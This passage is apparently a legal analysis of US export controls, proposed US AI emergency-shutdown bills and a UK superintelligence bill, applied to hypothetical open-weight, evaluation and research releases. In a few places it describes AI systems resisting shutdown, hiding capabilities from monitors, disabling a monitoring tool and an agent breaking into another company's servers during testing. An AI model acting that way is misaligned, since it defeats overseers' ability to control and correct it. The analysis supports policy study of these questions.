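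Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. But almost nobody outside Anthropic could obtain the weights of Fable 5, so officials needed a broader theory for the order and treated a foreign user's access to the running model as an export. Commerce could support that theory by pointing to distillation, in which a rival obtains some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers.

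Critics reply that BIS had long taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access, which would make little sense if BIS already had it. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

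Critics also point out that the order went far beyond its stated grounds. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from named countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked him whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether open-weight models with similar skills remained in unrestricted use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

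The critics have the better legal argument on hosted access, but the factual dispute is harder to judge. Sacks's account conflicts with Anthropic's, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that officials published no threshold or technical finding that would let outsiders decide between them.

The order influenced other developers, whether or not it was lawful. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release it broadly. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Consistent with that description, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary framework.

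### Is posting weights an export?

The critics' best argument about Fable 5 does not help the company in release A, because someone who downloads an open-weight release receives the whole model, while a foreign customer of a hosted model receives only its answers. If BIS can control any part of an AI system, it can probably control the weights, so the company needs the published exclusion.

Its argument depends on the order of events. If the company uploads the weights to an American server and then opens the page to everyone, nothing has left the country when the page goes live. The weights are published at that moment because anyone may take a copy, so the first download from abroad transmits something that BIS no longer controls.

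The rest of the regulations support this reading. BIS wrote a special rule that makes posting encryption software an export, which it would hardly have needed if every public upload already counted as one. It wrote another to keep gun files under control after publication. When it listed model weights in 2025, it exempted published models and did not require developers to get permission before publishing. In older guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), officials also told a software seller that he needed no licence for foreign customers if he made the software publicly available for no more than the cost of production and distribution.

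The government gains little by disputing whether weights count as technology or software. To control them under the regulations, it would have to treat them as one or the other, and the exclusion covers both.

The government has a stronger reply if it has already sent a letter. The exclusion applies to software that "has been made available", and the weights are still unpublished when the company decides to upload them. Officials could argue that the upload itself delivers the weights to foreigners, and that a company cannot escape a licence requirement by violating it so widely that the software counts as published. They could also cite a rule requiring authorisation for any act "causing" a release of controlled software to another person. These arguments are more convincing if the company uploads directly to a server abroad, because the file then crosses the border before anyone can download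 it.

Officials could also argue that the exclusion does not limit the statute. BIS says in Part 734 that the regulations describe how much of its legal authority it has used, not the full extent of that authority. Since Lutnick cited the 2018 Act as well as the regulations, officials might claim in a future letter that an interim control under the Act applies to weights regardless of the exclusion. But Lutnick wrote his requirement in the regulations' own terms, such as "deemed export", and courts usually expect an agency to follow its regulations until it changes them. BIS would have a stronger case if it amended section 734.7 to add weights to the exceptions for encryption and gun files, and a publisher would then have to rely on the First Amendment.

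As the regulations stood in August 2026, a company that had received no letter could post weights without a licence. The better reading of the text is that a company that has received a letter can do so too, but posting would be risky because no court has ruled on the point and the 2018 Act allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Most companies in that position would apply for a licence or sue before posting weights.

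### Applying the controls to the three releases

**Release A.** The company is most exposed between finishing the model and posting it, because the weights are then subject to the regulations and a letter from BIS can still have an effect. Joining the voluntary framework increases that exposure by giving officials up to 30 days' notice of a model they may dislike, but staying out also has risks, given Kessler's warning. Sending the weights to foreign testers before release is risky too. The rule on sharing material that an author means to publish may cover some of those transfers, but its examples are manuscripts and datasets, and BIS could say it does not cover a finished model.

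**Release B.** The evaluator can post its success rates and tasks without a licence, since they count as published once anyone can read them. Sharing drafts with foreign colleagues before then can require one. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes an American tester in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in California. If the results contain controlled information about making a pathogen, the message is a deemed export to the United Kingdom. Many such exports to allied countries need no licence under the Commerce rules, but the State Department has stricter rules for biological agents designed or modified for military use. Approval can take a month or more, while developers often want an evaluation finished within weeks.

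If an evaluator publishes its scores but withholds the most dangerous tasks as a precaution, the exclusion for published information does not cover those tasks, and the evaluator may need a licence to show them to a foreign colleague.

Some Commerce rules also restrict what Americans do, whether or not the information they use is controlled. One forbids them to provide a service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and his co-authors argue that a good-faith safety test should not count as such a service, but they want BIS to say so explicitly. The exclusion for published material would not settle the question, because it removes information and software from the regulations but leaves the rule on assistance in place.

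**Release C.** The university group has the strongest position. Its paper and code come from research it intends to publish, so the fundamental-research exclusion can protect both the final release and drafts shared with foreign students and co-authors. The group should check its agreements before relying on the exclusion. A company that lends it a closed model may demand the right to approve the paper, and a veto broader than needed to protect patents and confidential information would suspend the exclusion. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled weights that the company provides for the research. If the group publishes its method but withholds the list of dangerous topics, that list may become subject to the regulations in the same way as the evaluator's withheld tasks.

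### Chinese models and China's proposed ban

Many leading open models are Chinese, so an American publisher may be reposting or adapting Chinese weights. The regulations cover items in the United States wherever they were made, but the exclusion for published items also applies to Chinese models. Anyone in the United States can therefore repost GLM-5.2 without an export licence. If an American company fine-tunes the model and keeps the new weights private, BIS could control those weights because they are unpublished.

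China's commerce ministry has proposed a ban on exporting certain AI hacking tools. If the ministry adopts it, Chinese developers may soon face restrictions too. The effect on open-weight releases would depend heavily on whether the ministry treats a public upload as an export. If it does, a Chinese developer planning a release like release A might have to weaken its model or keep the weights in China.

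Such a ban would also weaken an argument against the June order. Critics pointed to new open models from Moonshot and Z.ai as evidence that an American control could achieve only a short delay. If China restricts the same skills, foreign attackers will have fewer substitutes for an American model, and Commerce will find it easier to justify stopping release A.

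## Reading the US bills that would let officials halt a release

Officials rely on older statutes, but Anthropic and several members of Congress have drafted six proposals for powers specific to AI models. None of the six was law in early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the bill text was still unavailable a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*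 (2026). The clauses below come from the July text, and the revision may word them differently.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government testers inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

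Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers a draft called the AEGIS Act, under which only a judge could halt a model. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes the most sweeping proposal, a ban on building or deploying superintelligence.

The answers below for the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts are based on the bills' text. The other answers come from sponsors' summaries and press reports, which describe the powers but seldom quote the clauses. A dash marks a point that those summaries and reports leave open.

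| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides, and must a judge agree first? | Open weights | Evaluations and papers | Exempt | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Homeland Security; no | Not directly, but rules could add them | Not covered | Academic, personal and non-commercial use; companies earning under $500 million from the system | $20 million a day |
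| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce; no | Covered | Not covered | Models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer; access mainly for development or evaluation | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce; — | Probably covered | — | — | Civil penalties, amount — |
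| MONITOR Act | None needed: release requires approval | Commerce; — | Probably covered | — | — | — |
| AEGIS Act (draft) | Imminent risk on the FRONTIER scale, from three listed causes | A judge, at Commerce's request; yes | Probably covered | — | Smaller developers | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None needed: a standing ban and a pause | A new federal agency; — | Probably covered | Possibly, through "circumvent" | — | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

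### What has to happen before officials can act

Of the six bills, only the Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have occurred before officials can use its emergency power. An incident qualifies if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals a capability or action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. It also qualifies if a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Only this last kind has a minimum level of harm, so a model that disabled a monitoring tool to finish a coding job faster could trigger the power even if nobody lost any money.

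The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that it therefore might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. Officials could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying once the agent reached another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. They would still have to show that OpenAI offered the system to outside customers, which the bill also requires.

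Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must first find a "present or impending" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident on the scale in the table. The model could contribute by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or other crime (such as extortion) without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

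AEGIS uses the same figures but lists fewer causes. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

AEGIS has the higher threshold, but it counts serious injuries, while the Kill Switch Act counts only deaths and damage. Suppose an attacker uses the model from release A to disable a hospital group's computers, killing 12 patients and causing $150 million in damage. Those losses exceed both Kill Switch figures. Under AEGIS they would only be evidence, and Commerce would still have to persuade a judge that a much worse attack was imminent. If the attack instead seriously injured 60 people, killed nobody and caused $80 million in damage, it would meet neither Kill Switch figure. An attack of that size would meet the AEGIS casualty figure if officials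 could foresee it.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading developers caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could still use the AEGIS power, because it requires only a risk. AEGIS and the FRONTIER Act are the greater concern for a company about to post a model for the first time, because a model that nobody outside the company has used will rarely have caused an incident.

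The FRONTIER Act also limits which risks count. It excludes information that a model gives out if people can find something substantially similar in "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). The company in release A could therefore cite a published hacking manual but not a rival's open-weight model. Yet the bill counts help with weapons only when that help "is not publicly available", and help from a rival model that anyone can download might well count as publicly available. A developer who argues that its release adds little marginal risk would want the sponsors to resolve this conflict between the two clauses.

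The SAFE AI Act would give officials more room for judgement. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes its emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Neither description sets a threshold in deaths or dollars, so much would depend on the safety standards the government set later.

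### When a judge sees the order

Under AEGIS, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model it considered dangerous, which would give the company some protection. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The order would stay in force while the department considered the request, and if it didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

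The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate procedure. The Secretary could begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order would take effect as soon as the developer receives it and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings.

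A developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. This gives developers an odd incentive not to ask for a hearing, because asking may add about a month to the wait. Without a request, the Secretary can issue a final order after ten days, and the developer can then sue. If the Secretary never issues a final order, the provisional one can block a release for 45 days and lapse without any court deciding whether the facts justified it.

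The bill lets courts hear claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A publisher could use that clause to challenge the power itself. It is less clear whether the clause covers the narrower claim that a particular order violates the publisher's right to free speech, even if the power is valid.

In exchange, developers would gain some protection from improvised orders. Any official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the emergency section. Officials could try to avoid that limit by citing another reason, such as the foreign military-intelligence users that Commerce cited in its June order against Anthropic. But the limit also covers actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a developer could use officials' own statements to show the real reason.

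### "Deploy" and "release"

The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer who posts weights lets the public do all four. The bill's sponsors clearly had open-weight releases in mind, since it also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment.

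The emergency power covers anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations. It applies regardless of revenue, although some of the bill's other duties have a minimum, so a non-profit laboratory that gave away such a model could receive an order.

The bill might cover smaller groups by accident. It counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. Suppose the university group in release C takes an open model that is already above the threshold, removes its knowledge of pathogens and posts the result. The bill could be read to mean that the group has trained a frontier model, even though it used only a tiny fraction of the computing power. The better reading is probably that a developer must have done the large-scale training itself, because the definition of a frontier developer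 refers to the computing power used in training. The sponsors could clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

Press accounts of MONITOR, SAFE and AEGIS use the word "release", which ordinarily includes posting weights. Who else counts as releasing a model is less clear. Under an approval system such as MONITOR's, a volunteer who reposts an unapproved model, or posts a version they compressed to fit on a laptop, has also released it in the everyday sense. The volunteer would face little legal risk if only the original developer had to get approval, but a ban on anyone releasing an unapproved model could cover thousands of people who have never trained one.

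### "Make available"

The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it operates the AI system, offers it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Training the system must also have required more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company that only posts weights could argue that a download page is not a "similar mechanism", because programmatic interfaces and hosted services both leave the provider in control of the running model.

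This protection is less secure than it looks, because Homeland Security would rewrite the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It must consider, among other factors, how developers make model weights available. The department could therefore try to bring open-weight developers in by rule, without another vote in Congress.

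The bill could also discourage open releases even when there is no emergency, because it would require every covered company to keep the technical ability to "shut down such technology". A large company that sells access to a hosted model and also posts the model's weights can switch off its own servers, but not the copies on other people's. If the department's rules required the ability to shut down every copy, the company would violate them by posting the weights and could not undo the violation. The company would argue that the duty covers only the systems it runs. That is the more natural reading of a bill about hosted services, but the department would write the rules and could choose the broader one.

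Academic users have a firmer exemption. The bill does not cover an organisation that operates the system, or makes it available, for personal, academic or non-commercial use "only". Because of the word "only", a university that posts weights under a licence allowing commercial use might lose the exemption, though hardly any university would come near the revenue threshold.

### "Circumvent"

Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, which include a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Circumventing a rule usually means getting around it for one's own benefit, for example by training a model through a foreign subsidiary. But a prosecutor might apply the word more broadly, to a researcher who publishes a way to train powerful models on hardware that the pause does not cover. The word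 "attempts" helps the researcher, since criminal attempts generally require intention, but the sponsors' summary specifies no mental element.

The definition of superintelligence increases the risk because it includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A developer of open weights cannot control how others fine-tune them, so a model might qualify because of someone else's changes. The definition might also cover some current products. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes today's leading models as solving complex, multistep problems expertly and independently. The bill would need a much tighter test if its sponsors mean to ban only systems that do not yet exist.

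### What an order can do after the download

Suppose the company in release A posts its weights on Monday and receives a FRONTIER Act order on Tuesday. It must take down its download page and stop offering the model through its own service, if the order covers both. The order would normally also cover any version that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the original's answers.

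Whichever models it covers, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A hosting site that kept the company's page online after learning of the order might be bound. A stranger who downloaded the weights and later posted a modified version probably would not be, because they are not working with the company. The Secretary could serve a separate order on a cloud provider that ran the model for customers only if the provider had itself trained a frontier model.

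An order issued after a model's release still stops the developer from improving the model and removes the most convenient source of copies. It might also give defenders time to repair the flaws that the model can exploit. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", which would require little when the company does not know who they are. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could do in a developer's data centre but not for copies the public has downloaded.

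The bills differ in how much warning they give officials before an upload. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its risk report with the model, which is too late to be useful. It would also require the largest developers to use independent evaluators licensed by Commerce, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. SAFE would have government testers examine models before deployment, and MONITOR would ban releasing a covered model before it is approved. These two bills are best suited to irreversible releases, but they also place the heaviest burden on developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

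The FRONTIER Act's fair-hearing rules could make the timing worse, because the Secretary must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. A determined developer could post the weights in that time. The Secretary may skip the notice when the risk is too imminent, and would probably argue for doing so on the grounds that an upload can't be undone. Developers of open weights might therefore receive less notice than developers of hosted models.

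### What defiance would cost

The June order kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days, from June 12 to July 1, by the dates in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. If a company defied a Kill Switch order for the same period, the maximum penalty would be:

19 days × $20 million a day = $380 million

The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum daily penalty would be nearly 15 times that. A company would need to earn about $7.3 billion a year from its system for its daily revenue to match the maximum penalty.

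These penalties are maximums, and Homeland Security would have to offer a hearing before imposing one and would consider the company's culpability, its record and its efforts to comply. Other violations of the bill carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, which is only $38 million over 19 days. The daily rate could matter more for open weights if the department decided that posting them put the company in permanent breach of the duty to keep a shutdown capability. A year of such a breach could cost the company up to $730 million.

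A company that wanted to challenge an order in court would do better to obey it and petition immediately than to defy it and wait for a penalty. Defiance would be even riskier under the FRONTIER Act. Its maximum civil penalty is lower, at $190 million for 19 days, but a person who wilfully violated an order, or induced someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. A defendant also could not contest a final order's validity during the government's enforcement action. For an individual engineer deciding whether to upload, the prison term would matter far more than the company's fine.

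### Evaluations and safety papers

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER Act would let officials forbid the publication of a test report or a research paper. The orders they authorize restrict what companies do with models. Under either bill, the evaluator in release B could publish its success rates and tasks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could also give the evaluator a model for testing without having "deployed" it.

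The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish more. They would have to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, and the largest developers would also have to publish their outside evaluators' reports. Developers could remove details to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but would have to explain what kind of material they had removed and why. An evaluator could do the same for release B by publishing the scores and describing the withheld tasks in general terms.

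Developers could impose confidentiality terms on evaluators with a Commerce licence, provided the terms were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In return, if a model that a licensed evaluator had assessed was involved in a catastrophe, victims could sue the evaluator only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. An independent evaluator without a licence would keep more freedom to publish but would not get that immunity.

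The paper in release C is safe under both bills, but the altered weights may not be. If a company under a FRONTIER Act order had lent the group its model, the order would normally cover the group's altered version too. The order could bind the group if the group knew about it and was working with the company to release that version, but the group could still publish its method. Under the superintelligence ban, whether the group could release the weights would depend on how the final text defined "circumvent" and whether it exempted safety research.

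### The case for and against the bills

Supporters argue that voluntary promises are too weak for systems that have already broken into other companies' networks. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, made a commercial argument in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He compared shutdown controls to a car's brakes and said that developers able to stop their systems would ship faster and win customers that their competitors could not. This argument applies well to hosted services but much less to developers of open weights.

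President Trump is the most powerful opponent. He has encouraged the industry to regulate itself, resisted measures that might slow it, and dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of "negative forces". In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with him that relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits.

Other critics think some bills are too weak or too slow to take effect. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The News International adds that the draft's thresholds are high and that Anthropic, which the law would regulate, wrote them. Anthropic's spokesperson called its policies "sensible". Hashim considers SAFE the strongest of the three bills he compared, but objects that most of its measures would take 18 months to start,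 though the emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

The sponsors also disagree about state law. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, praised it for replacing a "fifty-state patch" of rules with uniform standards. AEGIS would also override some state laws, but the revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE and MONITOR would let states keep stronger protections. Under those three bills, a publisher that satisfies the federal rules might still have to check those of California or New York.

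### Where the bills stand

The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post. The July FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a combined AI package that could reach the floor in December. He has not formally joined Trahan's revision.

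Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. SAFE's sponsors were still inviting comments when they published an outline of their proposal in November. Anthropic's draft remains a private proposal. Sanders and Casar have published their summary, but their ban would face the same obstacles as the milder bills.

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, and some Republicans support frontier safety rules, but Trump can veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for such rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If the Kill Switch Act passed in December, Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the shutdown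 rules, but it could issue emergency orders at once because that power does not depend on the rules.

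## Reading the UK superintelligence bill and the UK's emergency powers

British ministers have no power designed to stop a model release. The nearest proposal is a bill to ban superintelligence, under which researchers could face life imprisonment for some of the work they now do to make models safer. It has little chance of passing. In a crisis, ministers could use a general emergency law from 2004, and they are adding some narrower AI powers to a cyber security bill.

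### The superintelligence bill and its prospects

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach.

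Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. The Commons listed this one for its second reading, the first full debate, on November 13, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would go little further. Once the time for debate runs out, a single MP's objection can stop such a bill from advancing.

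The clauses below come from the May 2026 text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the version Sobel presented may word some of them differently. Pinsent Masons quotes the September definition of a superintelligent system, which refers to "its capability" where the May text has "its capabilities", but this makes no legal difference. The firm's outline of the September bill also matches the May text. Both include a ban, limits on precursors, a duty to seek an international agreement, and fines or imprisonment. Individual clauses may still differ, so a lawyer should check the official text before relying on one.

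### The offence of facilitating development

Clause 3 of the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Few publishers would expect their model to meet that definition, but clause 7 would punish work that falls far short of it.

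Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system "or facilitate the development of" one. Facilitation includes activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in any of four precursor skills: attacking computer networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the model can exercise it without meaningful human direction. This part of the offence would take effect only after the Home Secretary specified the skills in regulations, which the bill requires the Home Secretary to do.

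A prosecutor would therefore need to prove only that someone deliberately made a model much better at autonomous hacking, not that they wanted to build superintelligence. Clause 7 also rules out three defences to the intentional offence: that the defendant meant to do good, that the defendant was following a voluntary safety code, and that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

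The offence may need to be broad, because nobody can be sure in advance which training run would produce a superintelligent system, and a ban on only the finished system might come too late. A research exemption would also be easy to claim, since almost any AI company could describe its work as research. But clause 7 treats a company that trains a model to attack networks for profit the same as one that does so to test whether the model is safe to release. The second company's motive would matter only at sentencing, when the court must consider any steps the offender took to limit the risk.

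Clause 7 also covers recklessness, which clause 8 defines in two parts. The defendant's activities must have carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. The defendant must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

The bill makes the first part easy to prove by presuming a substantial risk if the activities "have resulted in, or are materially connected with," a material improvement in a precursor skill. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software flaws and the model also becomes much better at exploiting them. The company did not design the training to improve the model's hacking, so the intentional offence may not apply, but the presumption still applies. The prosecution would also have to show that the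 company behaved unreasonably, unless the company had broken official safety rules in a way connected with the risk. In that case, the court would treat the company as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Clause 8 allows contrary evidence about the broken rules but has no such wording for the presumption of risk. A court would probably let a defendant rebut the presumption anyway, though a prosecutor could argue that the difference was deliberate.

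The bill mentions free expression only once, in its definition of manipulation, which excludes persuading people to do things that Article 10 protects. This exclusion narrows one of the four skills but does not protect a researcher who publishes a paper or a model.

### The ban on automating AI research

Clause 14 creates a separate offence of intentionally working on an "accelerant", a goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The bill requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as an accelerant. Automated AI research means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or strongly influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

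The definition covers devising evaluation methods and testing AI systems, and it has no exception for safety work. An evaluator who lets an AI agent invent hacking tests and run them overnight could commit the offence unless they approve each stage in advance. The clause would also affect leading developers' current work. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham read MPs a letter in which AISI said that AI companies now use AI to build their next models.

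### Prison, fines and responsibility for other people

An individual convicted under clause 7 could go to prison for life. Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automating AI research, although it cites a subsection of clause 14 that does not exist. Clause 17 sets the maximum fine for a company or other organisation at £18 million or 10% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

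| Annual turnover | 10% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Maximum extra fine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £5 million | £18 million | 36% | about £6,850 |
| £400 million | £40 million | £40 million | 10% | about £54,800 |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of £180 million. Below that level, the maximum fine is a larger share of income for smaller organisations. A non-profit evaluator with an income of £3 million a year could in theory be fined six times its annual income.

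After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of relevant "artefacts", which include model weights, evaluation datasets, research records and any copies. It must then order them destroyed unless investigators need them or they are evidence. A convicted research group could therefore lose the records that other scientists need to check its published results.

Under clause 22, an individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it too. English law on aiding usually requires the helper to have intended to help. Clause 22 instead gives individuals a defence only if they show that they had no intention of taking part, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

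Suppose a British start-up takes the unlearning code from release C, changes one sign and trains a model to design pathogens. The code's author did not take part in that training in any ordinary sense, but a prosecutor might call them partly responsible. If the author's paper warned that people could reverse the code, the author would find it hard to show that they could not have known about the danger. Leaving out the warning would make that defence easier, so the safety law would give researchers a bad incentive to omit such warnings.

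### Secret tests and emergency directions

Under clause 25, an inspector could enter business premises and test a company's AI system without a judge's approval. The inspector could order the company not to watch the test and not to "retain, copy or disclose the design, content or detailed results". Disobeying would be punishable by up to two years in prison under clause 30. The Home Secretary could publish only general conclusions that did not reveal how the test worked.

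Secrecy makes sense here because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass. But a company that thought the test was flawed could not publish a detailed reply, and outside scientists could not check who was right. The ban does not cover tests that a company or an independent evaluator runs for itself.

The Home Secretary would also have two ways to stop work quickly. A suspension notice under clause 26 requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the activity could contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction under clause 29 requires no wrongdoing, only that the Home Secretary reasonably believes that a precursor skill in someone's AI system "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to British security, and that the direction is necessary to reduce that risk.

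An emergency direction must set out the evidence behind it and can last up to six months. The Home Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only after reviewing the risk and explaining the reasons to Parliament. A provisional order under the American FRONTIER Act could last only 45 days, and officials would first have to find a risk of harm on a stated scale. Clause 29 sets no such scale, but it requires the Home Secretary to consider less restrictive measures, a requirement that a company could rely on in court. The bill creates no special appeal, so the company would have to seek judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging an official decision.

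### Applying the bill to the three releases

**Release A.** The company would probably be in legal trouble before it posted anything. If it set out to improve the model's hacking skills, the training would be an offence. Removing cyber data might not be enough, because Moonshot's weakened model still beat its predecessor, and a court could call that a material improvement. A rival's earlier release of something better would be no defence, because the bill's test is the increase in the system's own skill.

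OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking as a worst-case test, which would be even harder to defend. Under clause 7, a British company that ran the same test could commit the intentional offence if the training produced, or was designed to produce, a material gain in skills that the model could use without human direction. The company would then have to either publish weights without one of the most informative safety tests or risk prosecution for running it.

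Anyone who posted the weights could commit a further offence if they recklessly helped others to develop superintelligence. An emergency direction could stop the upload only if it arrived in time.

A foreign company faces much less legal risk. Under clause 38, the activities must take place in the United Kingdom, meaning that a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps happens there. A company that trained a model in California and posted it on an American server would not commit an offence just because people in Britain downloaded it. A British evaluator who rented the same server could commit one, because the organisational work would happen in Britain.

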